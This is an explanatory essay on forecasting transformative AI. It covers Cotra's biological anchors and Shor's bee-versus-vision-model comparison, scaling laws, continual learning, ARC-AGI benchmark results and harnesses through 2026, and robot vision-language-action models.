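R is the FLOP needed for training, C is the FLOP available in 2020, and g is the factor by which available computation grows each year, counting better algorithms as extra computation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) estimates that training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. If transformative AI needed a trillion times as much and g were 3.6, the formula would give 2042. Cotra weighted several estimates of R, the "anchors" in "Bio Anchors", and her median date was about 2050.

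Cotra claimed that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of computation. This was part of her evidence that brains and computers could be measured on the same scale. If the comparison were badly wrong for bees, it would be hard to trust it for people.

### Shor's bees and the vision model

Eleni Shor, an Open Philanthropy intern who posted as guicost, checked the claim in 2021 by comparing bees and software on few-shot image classification, the task of sorting new pictures into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. She admitted that the theoretical case for this task was not very strong, but it was convenient because researchers had tested both bees and machines on it.

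Her figures for bees came from an experiment by Shaowu Zhang and colleagues (2004). A bee entered a maze and passed a sample picture. From the next chamber, it could see four pictures on a far wall, each with a tube in the middle. The tube in the matching picture led to sugar solution, and the first tube the bee landed on counted as its choice. The pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape.

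During training, the correct picture was always identical to the sample. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose it about 60% of the time, against 25% by chance. They did equally well with sets of pictures they had never seen. In a harder test, no picture was identical to the sample, and the bees had to choose a different one of the same kind, such as another landscape. They again chose correctly about 60% of the time.

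The bees had learned to match identical pictures and carried the skill over to categories, which is a sign of adaptability, but how they did it is less clear. All the landscapes had a horizon with sky above it, so a bee could have matched them on a few visual features without any general idea of a landscape. The bees also earned sugar for correct choices during the tests. Zhang and colleagues kept each test short to prevent learning, but Shor calculates that every bee made about 28 visits in one of the category tests, so they may have learned something during it.

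For the machine, Shor chose a 2019 model by Lee and colleagues. In this model, a previously trained neural network reduces each picture to a list of useful features. A simple classifier then learns to use those features to separate examples of new categories. Only the classifier learns at this stage and the rest stays fixed, roughly as in an insect's mushroom body. Other models scored up to about 90%, but Shor wanted the one closest to the bees.

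The model had to choose among five categories and the bees among four, so their scores were not directly comparable. Shor treated a bee as making a separate yes-or-no decision about each category, with a fixed error rate. Adding a fifth category lowered the bees' expected score from 60% to about 55%.

| | Honey bees | Vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Choices offered | 4 | 5 |
| Score by guessing | 25% | 20% |
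| Actual score | about 60% | 72.8% |
| Score on a five-way task | about 55% (estimated) | 72.8% |
| Picture size in pixels | about 20 × 20 (as a bee sees it) | 32 × 32 |
| FLOP per choice | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^7 |

The last row needs the most explanation, since bees don't perform floating-point arithmetic. Shor asked how much computation a computer would need to imitate the bee's brain well enough to do the task equally well. Her estimate has two parts:

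- signals between neurons: 10^9 synapses × 0.3 signals per second × 10 FLOP = 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s;
- each neuron's "decision" whether to fire: 10^6 neurons × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^10 FLOP/s.

The total for the whole brain is 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s. She counted only the mushroom bodies, about a third of the brain, which leaves roughly 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s. If a choice takes five seconds, that comes to 2 × 10^10 FLOP. For the vision model, she took the compute used by a similar but larger network and scaled it down for fewer layers and smaller images, which gave 2 × 10^7 FLOP.

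On these figures, the bee uses a thousand times more computation and gets a lower score. If the same ratio held for people, a transformative model would need a thousandth of the human brain's computing power. Shor put the brain at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so the model would need 10^10 to 10^14, whereas Cotra's central estimate was 10^16. A smaller model takes less computation to run and usually needs less training data, so the computation needed for training falls even further. This change alone moved Cotra's median date from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor was too unsure of the result to recommend that date and tentatively suggested 2045.

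### How well the comparison holds up

The thousandfold ratio could be far off. The bee uses about 17 times as much computation as the model if every uncertain quantity in the bee estimate takes its lowest value in Shor's source, and about 90,000 times as much if every one takes its highest. Marshall and Barron's lower figure for synapses hardly changes the estimate, because most of the total comes from the neurons' firing decisions.

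The five seconds are also a guess. Zhang and colleagues did not report how long a choice took, and Shor worked out only that a whole visit lasted less than about 30 seconds. In the experiment with coloured card flowers, honey bees took 0.6 seconds on average to choose correctly, which would make the ratio about 120. A commenter on Shor's post suggested a correction in the opposite direction, pointing out that engineers can cut such a network's computation at least tenfold with little loss of accuracy, by using less precise numbers or skipping weights close to zero.

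Shor concluded that the result somewhat supported Cotra's approach, because a thousandfold gap was not much larger than the uncertainty in the brain estimates. This standard is lenient, and a method that allows such a large gap may be useful for rough forecasts but cannot be used to determine whether a particular machine has reached the level of a bee.

#### One task against many

The vision model can only classify pictures. A bee uses the same brain to fly, navigate, judge distance and find food, and its mushroom bodies process smells as well as sights. Counting nearly all of their activity toward a single choice makes the bee look inefficient. Shor thought this was probably the largest bias against bees and did not know how to correct it.

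Joseph Carlsmith, whose 2020 report on the brain supplied most of Shor's neural figures, guessed that image classification uses 0.3% to 10% of the human visual cortex. If the bee used the same share of its mushroom bodies to make a choice, that choice would take between 6 × 10^7 and 2 × 10^9 FLOP. The bee would then use about three to a hundred times as much computation as the model and still score lower.

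Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in the comments on Shor's post. He guessed that a transformative model might need a twentieth of the computation of a human brain, rather than a thousandth, which by his reckoning also gave a date of around 2045. His adjustment was smaller because transformative work would require fairly general abilities, so such a model would be less specialised than a picture classifier.

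#### What the bees could see

Shor estimates that a bee's eye has a resolution of about 100 by 100 pixels and that, from where the bees chose, each picture filled only about 20 by 20 of them. The model received more than twice as many pixels.

Poor eyesight may explain the bees' 60% score better than poor learning does. They scored no higher when the correct picture was identical to the sample, so difficulty recognising categories probably didn't hold them back. Alternatively, Shah suggested that a bee may know the right answer but sometimes fly elsewhere because it wants something else. Either way, the score understates what the bees had learned.

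A weak score also makes the bees easy to match. The participant who had defended Bostrom thought someone could plausibly have made the same comparison in the 1990s and found that computer vision matched the bees. If so, matching them now is little evidence of recent progress.

#### Training and evolution

Shor counted the computation used for each choice but not for the training beforehand. At her rate, the bee's 80 training visits come to about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP, enough for the model to process 80,000 pictures once. Developers usually pass tens of thousands of pictures through a network many times, and training on a picture takes more computation than running the trained network on it. Counting training on both sides could therefore shrink the machine's advantage or reverse it.

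But evolution had also prepared the bee, and whether that counts as training changes the result more than any other choice. Another of Cotra's anchors estimates the computation performed by the nervous systems of all the animals in evolutionary history. Published summaries put it anywhere from about 10^41 to 10^45 FLOP. Nematode worms are so numerous that Cotra could ignore every other animal in the estimate. Even this figure is not an upper limit, because rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment.

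Counting all of evolution against the bee would be excessive, because much of it shaped immunity, digestion and other things unrelated to learning, and the bee inherits only what its genome can carry. Moravec puts an insect genome at a few hundred million bits. The largest Llama 3.1 model, at the usual 16 bits per weight, takes up more than ten thousand times as much. A bee can therefore inherit a good learning rule and a well-designed eye, but not a vast collection of pictures. Still, a short set of instructions can take a great deal of work to find, and nobody has shown that engineers could find the bee's easily.

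The most sensible solution is to compare equivalent stages. A comparison of total resources should set evolution and the bee's life against the model's training and the research that produced its design. A comparison of adaptability should start with a newly emerged bee and a trained model, and measure how each copes with something new. Shor leans towards the second approach, since she compares a bee's learning during its life to GPT-3's in-context learning. She also judges that bees need far fewer examples to learn than the vision models do, although bees use computation less efficiently.

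#### The missing algorithm

A computer as powerful as a bee's brain will not behave like a bee until someone writes the right program. One commenter on Shor's post objected that Cotra's method assumes researchers will know the right algorithm by the time the hardware is available. Cotra gave about 10% weight to the possibility that all her anchors were too low, but the rest of her forecast assumes that a suitable way of learning will exist.

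A date forecast with the biological anchors method cannot refute people who think AI needs new ideas, because the method assumes either that they are wrong or that the ideas will arrive in time.

### What became of the method

By 2026, Cotra's main forecast for transformative AI looked too late. Astral Codex Ten traces most of the error to her estimate of how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Cotra had said she spent the least time on this part. Her main source covered image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, when the computation needed to achieve a given result halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with efficiency rising about 30% a year. Epoch AI's later data showed a rise of about 200% a year.

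Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, instead of the 3.6-fold that Cotra and a later version of her model had projected. In the simple formula above, the trillionfold gap then closes in 2032 instead of 2042. A full recalculation of the later model gave 2030. Faster growth also makes the bee comparison less important, because a thousandfold reduction in training computation now closes the gap less than three years sooner, rather than about five and a half.

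Astral Codex Ten defends the rest of the method, arguing that more computation did drive progress after 2020 and that no change of paradigm upset the calculation. Critics had seen part of the problem early. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued that the model was overconfident because it treated the rate of algorithmic progress as a fixed number when it was very uncertain.

A commenter at Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had favoured a respectable-sounding date, and that Cotra might have offset a higher estimate of algorithmic progress by changing other parts of her model. Someone replied that only one suitable study existed at the time, which left her little room to choose. The commenter answered that she did have room, because she later shortened her forecast by changing several other parts of the model. Motives are hard to establish from outside, but a model with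 so many adjustable parts needs checking against something other than whether its date sounds reasonable.

The revised dates are forecasts of transformative AI. The revisions drew on data about chips, budgets and algorithms, and did not require evidence that a machine could learn as quickly as a bee.

### What a fair test would measure

Zhang's maze could serve as part of a fair test. Researchers would show a machine the same pictures at 20 by 20 pixels and train it only to match identical ones, with about 80 rewarded attempts. They would then test whether it could match categories without further training. They would also have to report its earlier training data, because the task would be much easier for a machine already trained on labelled flowers and landscapes.

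One maze would still measure only one ability. Another commenter on Shor's post proposed asking how much of a bee's behaviour engineers could reproduce by combining existing programs in a drone. This would test breadth, but a drone with a hand-built routine for every known behaviour could pass without being adaptable. The test therefore needs surprises, such as a reward that moves, a damaged limb or an object that has to be used in an unfamiliar way. For each one, researchers could record:

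- how many attempts, and how much time, the system needs before it performs well;
- how quickly it changes its behaviour when the rule changes;
- how well it still does what it learned earlier;
- whether engineers had to alter it between tasks;
- how much computation and energy it used, with preparation listed separately.

Researchers should choose the tasks before they know which ones the machine can do, or they will repeat the old habit of comparing insects and machines on tasks that machines already do well. They should also expect mixed results. A machine might learn to match pictures faster than a bee but fail to find its way home, and a single label such as "insect-level" would hide that difference.

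## What scaling improves in language models and what it leaves fixed

Shor compared her bees with a small picture classifier, but the case for scaling rests mainly on language models. Researchers can predict fairly accurately how much better a language model will get at guessing text as it grows, but this doesn't establish whether it will also get better at handling the unfamiliar. The main evidence on handling the unfamiliar comes from a series of puzzle tests, which the best AI systems went from failing to passing in 2025 and 2026.

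### A formula for prediction error

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss there is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if p is 1, and about 1.95 if p is one in seven. The overall loss, L, is the average over a large sample of text.

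Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that L falls smoothly as models, data and computation grow. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

- N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens.
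- E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Their estimate was 1.69.
- A ÷ N^α is the extra error from having too few weights, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B ÷ D^β is the extra error from having too little data, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by building a model with 70 billion weights and training it on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size and that much data, the formula gives 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936. With ten times the weights and ten times the data, it gives 1.690 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.814. This takes about a hundred times the computation and halves the part of the error that scaling can remove. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token rises from about 14% to about 16%.

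The curve's constants are less certain than its shape. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed much of the data from a published graph and estimated a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69.

The formula describes average error on text similar to the training text, and large errors in rare situations barely change that average. If one kind of situation makes up a millionth of the text and the model's loss there is 10 points higher than elsewhere, the extra loss adds only 0.00001 to L. A situation that never comes up in the text adds nothing, so a model could fail at it completely without any effect on the curve.

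Still, predicting text well takes some adaptability. If a story defines an invented word on its first page, a model has to use that definition to predict later pages. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, found that larger models gained more from examples in their input than smaller ones did. Scaling therefore improved this in-context learning as a by-product, but the formula does not predict how far the improvement extends to new kinds of task.

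### Why the weights stop changing

The simplest way to make a language model adapt would be to keep training it while people use it. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They taught a small network the addition facts involving the number one, then trained it on those involving two. After a single round of training on the new facts, it could no longer answer the old problems properly.

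Training a network on a new task can make it worse at an earlier one, as an example with two weights shows. The network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1. The first task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, which the network already does. The second is to output 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Since x₂ is 0, training changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The network now outputs 4 on the first task instead of 2.

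Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and training would find them if both examples stayed in the data. Developers therefore often mix old data with new, but they then have to keep the old data and use more computation for each update. The fly's mushroom body reduces the problem by using mostly separate cells for different smells, whereas in a standard network most weights take part in most tasks.

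It is unclear whether larger models forget less when they learn new tasks. In *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) found that large pre-trained networks forgot less as the models and their training data grew. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that larger models forgot more, in a study of language models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights, although this may be because the larger models could do more to begin with. The type of training also matters. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that models taught new tasks by reinforcement learning kept more of their existing abilities than models taught by imitating correct answers.

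#### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They gave a network a long sequence of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two categories of picture from a set of a thousand. Before each task, they reset the network's output layer so that old answers could not interfere. They then trained it on 1,200 pictures and tested it on 200 others to measure how well it learned the new task, regardless of what it had forgotten.

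An earlier preprint of the work reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a linear network, which can only multiply its inputs by weights and add them up. The tasks had not become harder, so the long training had damaged the network's ability to learn.

The researchers found a similar decline in a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. They changed the friction between its feet and the floor every two million steps, and a standard reinforcement learning method became much worse at coping with the changes. In the networks that declined, many units had stopped responding, the weights had grown large, and the remaining units increasingly duplicated one another. Restarting a few little-used units at a time largely prevented the decline. This is one of several proposed ways to keep weights changing during use.

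These networks were far smaller than a modern language model and had no broad training beforehand. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied models closer to present systems in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They trained two versions of a model with a billion weights, one on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion, then gave both the same further training to follow instructions. The version trained on more text did more than 2% worse on several standard tests. They concluded that long training makes the weights more sensitive to later changes. But 3 trillion tokens is 3,000 per weight, against 20 in the DeepMind example, so the result comes from a model trained on an unusually large amount of text for its size.

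Companies also have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. Millions of people use the same copy of a model, and a change learned from one person would affect everyone else. A model that kept changing would also differ from the version its developers had tested.

### Adapting with fixed weights

In-context learning is the fastest way for a model to adapt. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described a simple form of it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Some parts of a transformer find an earlier appearance of the current token and make the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. This lets the model continue a pattern that was not in its training data. More elaborate circuits can apparently do the same with abstract patterns. But the input has a maximum length, and the model loses whatever drops out of it.

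OpenAI measured how much losing earlier input can matter on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. A program called a harness sends each picture of the game to the model and passes the model's moves back. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see only about the last forty pictures.

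OpenAI then kept the model's reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, a method called compaction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the experiment shows that fixed weights were not the only thing limiting the model's score.

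A model can keep what it has learned for longer by writing notes and reading them in a later session. While playing these games, OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra noted which screen positions rotated an object or lengthened an arm, and in which order to use them. Notes work well for facts and plans but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as the small corrections an animal makes when it walks on sand. A mistaken note can also mislead the model every time the model reads it, and a person or program has to find the right note among thousands.

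A model can also spend longer on each problem by writing out its reasoning, trying several answers or writing a program to search for one. This works best when it can check the result. In a puzzle with worked examples, it can reject any rule that does not reproduce them. But the number of possible rules grows quickly with their length. If a rule has five steps, each chosen from 50 basic operations, there are 50⁵, or more than 300 million, rules to try. Good guesses about where to look therefore matter as much as computing power. Unless the model saves the answer, it has to repeat the work the next time it gets the same problem.

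The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, thinks this kind of reasoning has a deeper limit. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is right. It adds that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge of a field in this way. That claim is too strong, since a chemist reasons far better about reactions than a lawyer does, but people often make progress in a new field before anyone can check their answers.

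Retraining is the only common method that changes the weights permanently. Developers collect new data, train another version and release it to everyone. The new knowledge then takes up no space in the input, and the model can become as fluent in a new skill as in any other. But the process often takes months, people decide what the model should learn, and the new version can forget things the old one knew. The system of model, company and customers does adapt, but much more slowly than a fly that learns to avoid a smell after one shock.

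### Puzzles without instructions

Chollet considers a system more intelligent if it learns from less experience, and in 2019 he designed the first ARC-AGI test to measure this. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed shape, or to move each object until it hits a wall. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers does not help much.

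The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. It has the same format, but its rules combine more steps. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second. More than 400 untrained people took part in tests of whether humans could solve the second set.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the single puzzle with a game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to find out by experimenting. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation keeps 55 semi-private for testing commercial models and reserves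 the other 55 for its competition.

People usually need a few minutes per game. The foundation recruited 486 members of the public and gave each candidate game to ten of them. It says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished every level of each game. But OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

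That figure is low partly because the scoring rule is strict. For each completed level, the score is

(human actions ÷ player's actions)²

where "human actions" is the median among the people who completed it. Someone who needs 20 actions against a median of 10 gets 25%, and someone who needs 100 gets 1%. The formula allows a small bonus for beating the median and gives later levels more weight. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

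### From less than 1% to almost 100%

Early results on the first ARC-AGI test supported doubts about scaling. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much more capable model, scored only 5% in 2024. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most approaches stayed below 20% until 2024.

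Two changes then raised scores quickly. In the 2024 competition, a team reached 53.5% by briefly retraining a model on each puzzle's examples. At the end of that year, OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models without such methods still do poorly on the test.

The best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0% in May 2025. That year's competition winner reached 24% with a model of only 4 billion weights. By September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the same score for that model and 95.8% for a newer one, GPT-6.2, in November.

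Scores on the games rose even faster.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.78% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI), harness not named | 100.00% |

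Opus 4.6's score of 0.50% depends on how the foundation defined the human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the foundation originally used the second-best of the ten testers, which gave the model only 0.25%. An April revision used the median instead. The score is below 1% with either baseline, so the overall conclusion is the same.

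The two Astra results come from the same month and differ because of the harness, not the model. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model has to keep its own visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between moves and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even the one labelled "none", so extra reasoning made very little difference once Astra could carry its state forward.

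The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers such settings fair because they are general and available to every customer, but rejects a harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. An earlier experiment shows that a harness built around some games may not help on others. Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around a few public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

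#### Actions and costs

With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people even after they began to finish the games.

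A few moves in the game can take a great deal of computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Most of that pays for their time, and ARC Prize estimates that the energy the brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra therefore does much better by Chollet's standard than by Wang's, which also counts computation.

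### Adaptability or preparation

Supporters of scaling can point out that the games are the kind of test sceptics had asked for. Players get no instructions, the test games are private, and trial and error lowers the score. Within six months, the best result rose from almost zero to above that of the typical human, though the models' weights still normally stayed fixed during use. The settings that helped most, keeping earlier reasoning and summarising old events, are not specific to these games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited Opus 5's gains to stronger logical reasoning, which helped it explore and plan in unfamiliar games.

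Part of the earlier gap may also have come from the way the games looked. To check this, *DiG-bench* (2026) replaced five public ARC-AGI-3 games with text games that used similar logic, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. The match was imperfect because some of the original puzzles are spatial, but the result suggests that a low score could reflect trouble with pictures as well as with discovering rules.

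It is harder to show that scaling caused the improvement. Anthropic has not explained what changed in Opus 5, and outsiders cannot separate the effect of more computation from that of better methods. ARC Prize (2025) considers reasoning systems as important an invention as language models, and said at the end of that year that human-level AI would still need new ideas. The scores are evidence for scaling if long reasoning is a modest addition to language models, but for a new paradigm if it is as important an invention as ARC Prize believes.

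The main alternative explanation is that developers prepared their models for the tests. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen without anyone seeing the private puzzles. A model generates similar puzzles, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a private puzzle may be close to one the model has practised. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Its best example is Google's Gemini 3, which used the tests' number codes for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the codes or named the test. This is good evidence that the model had seen such puzzles, but it does not show how much the practice helped.

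The evidence about ARC-AGI-3 is less direct. Anthropic finished Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder also describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on the previous model, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a game with common mechanics, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that kind of game. Nobody can tell from his results what Anthropic trained on, and a private test of one model does not explain the later scores from other companies.

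The results would still be useful if a model had practised on similar games, because the private games are designed to differ from the public ones and the model would have to work out new rules. It might have learned a general way to explore, much as evolution prepared bees for flowers, and that is a real form of adaptability within that kind of game. But it would be a mistake to treat the score as evidence about situations that resemble neither the games nor the practice.

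A language model can be good at finding a rule from examples, as ARC-AGI-2 requires, but poor at finding one by experiment, as ARC-AGI-3 requires. ARC Prize's results list Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on the first, at 83.9%, but reached 72.44% on the second. The list doesn't name the harnesses used, and these may account for some of the difference.

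Simple methods can also solve some of the puzzles. Nicky Case and Nora Danger wrote a program with no neural network that searches for short rules, guided by built-in knowledge of shapes and objects. Their self-published paper, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, reports that it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. The program scored several times higher than the best language models of May 2025, though few people would call it as adaptable as a bee. A high score on a much harder game takes more than such a program, but a neat grid with exact rules still suits a computer unusually well.

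The games are much simpler and more predictable than an insect's surroundings. Nothing changes until the player moves, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a fixed way to win. A bee has to act before a gust of wind carries it past the flower, with blurred vision and a body that may be damaged, though no bee could finish one of these games. ARC Prize acknowledges the games' limits and does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. The scores are strong evidence that machines with fixed weights can learn unfamiliar rules from little experience, but weak evidence about how such machines would cope in an insect's surroundings.

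ARC-AGI-3 also measures only part of what a fair comparison with an insect would need. It counts how much experience a player uses, and the Standard harness stays the same from game to game. But each game is a separate trial, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a player still remembers the first game after playing fifty others. A model could score 100% and still have to rediscover the rules once its notes and history were gone.

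## Robots on the tasks insects do

The games in ARC-AGI-3 don't change until the player moves, but a robot has to act while its surroundings change. To prepare robots for this, some engineers train one large model on many robots and tasks, while others build small controllers that copy how insects navigate or walk. Robots running the large models now attempt a wide range of unfamiliar household jobs, though they still fail fairly often. Each small controller does only one job but needs very little computing.

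### How a large robot model works

Most large robot models are vision-language-action models. Engineers take a network that already links pictures with text and train it further to produce movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a leading example from their own company, Physical Intelligence, so its results are company claims. The model has about 5 billion weights and can receive:

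- pictures from up to four cameras, including some from the last few seconds;
- the positions of the robot's joints;
- the task in words, such as "clean the kitchen", and the current step, such as "open the fridge door";
- pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image model generates;
- the speed and quality the operator wants.

The model is trained much like a language model, to assign higher probability to recorded movements, given the pictures and instructions that went with them. It outputs small movement commands in batches of 50. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 and then switches to a newer batch, so at 50 commands a second its plan changes two or three times a second.

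The recordings include failures and clumsy attempts, so each has labels for its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. Operators later ask for quality 5 with no mistakes. In a laundry-folding experiment, adding lower-quality recordings could make a model worse if it was trained without these labels, but a model trained with them kept improving. Both sides of the scaling debate can use this result, because more data helped reliably only after a change in method, but the change was modest. Variety also mattered, since removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

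Engineers usually adapt such a model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on recordings of that task. π0.7 can do some short new tasks without fine-tuning, such as pressing the plunger of a French press. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, because the job has many stages and can take five minutes. A person therefore coached it with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The engineers then used the coaching sessions to train a version of the model that generates the instructions itself. With that version, the robot worked alone about as well as it did with a live coach.

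Nobody had to steer the robot's arms through the new job, which saves a lot of work. But the coach had already worked out the steps, and the robot could not repeat the job alone until engineers had retrained part of the system. A bumblebee can learn the ball task by watching three demonstrations, without a coach to work out the steps or engineers to retrain it.

### Unfamiliar rooms, objects and robots

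Physical Intelligence tested its π0.7 model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. Each of the 14 scenarios had three to six instructions, and the company reports that the robot followed a high proportion of them. Across the company's experiments, success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. Ai and colleagues admit that the training data is so large and varied that they cannot always tell whether a task is new to the model.

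π0.7's most impressive result came from folding shirts. Most of its folding data came from a small two-armed robot, and none came from the larger, heavier robot used in the test. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators steering the larger robot by remote control succeeded in 80.6% and completed slightly more of the task on average. They had an average of 375 hours' experience but had never folded a shirt with that robot. The model did more than copy its training data, because it gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms better than the tilted grip in the data.

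In other tests, results varied widely between models. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared several on four real tasks: cleaning a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. The best was π0, an early predecessor of π0.7. ACT, a much smaller model, did fairly well in familiar conditions but much worse when the objects were in different positions, and it nearly always failed with new objects. Two other large models succeeded only about 13% of the time even in familiar conditions, so size alone does not explain π0's lead. *MobileManiBench* (2026) tested a robot with a moving base and varied the objects and the scenes separately.

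| Model | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7, company's own tests | often above 90% | 60–80% |
| π0, four household tasks | about 72% | about 58% with new objects |
| ACT, same four tasks | 48% | 5% with new objects |
| *MobileManiBench* model | 59.6% | 28.2% with new objects and scenes |

The tasks differ, so the rows can be used to compare how far each model's performance fell, but not to rank the models overall. In *MobileManiBench*, the success rate was lower when only the objects were new (39.2%) than when only the scene was new (51.3%).

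Entirely new tasks are harder still. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model averaged a 24% success rate on unfamiliar tasks over five repetitions. On familiar tasks, it took meat off a grill every time but never placed cups correctly.

Extra pre-training can help robots most when conditions change. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compared a model called VLAct with a similar one that lacked its extra pre-training. On short, familiar tasks with one arm, VLAct led by 92.5% to 77.5%. On long tasks outside the training conditions, scored by steps completed, it led by 82.5% to 47.5%. These figures come from ten runs per task, so chance could have affected them considerably. A robot with a true success rate of 80% has about a one in eight chance of succeeding in six or fewer of ten runs.

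### Damaged bodies and six-legged walking

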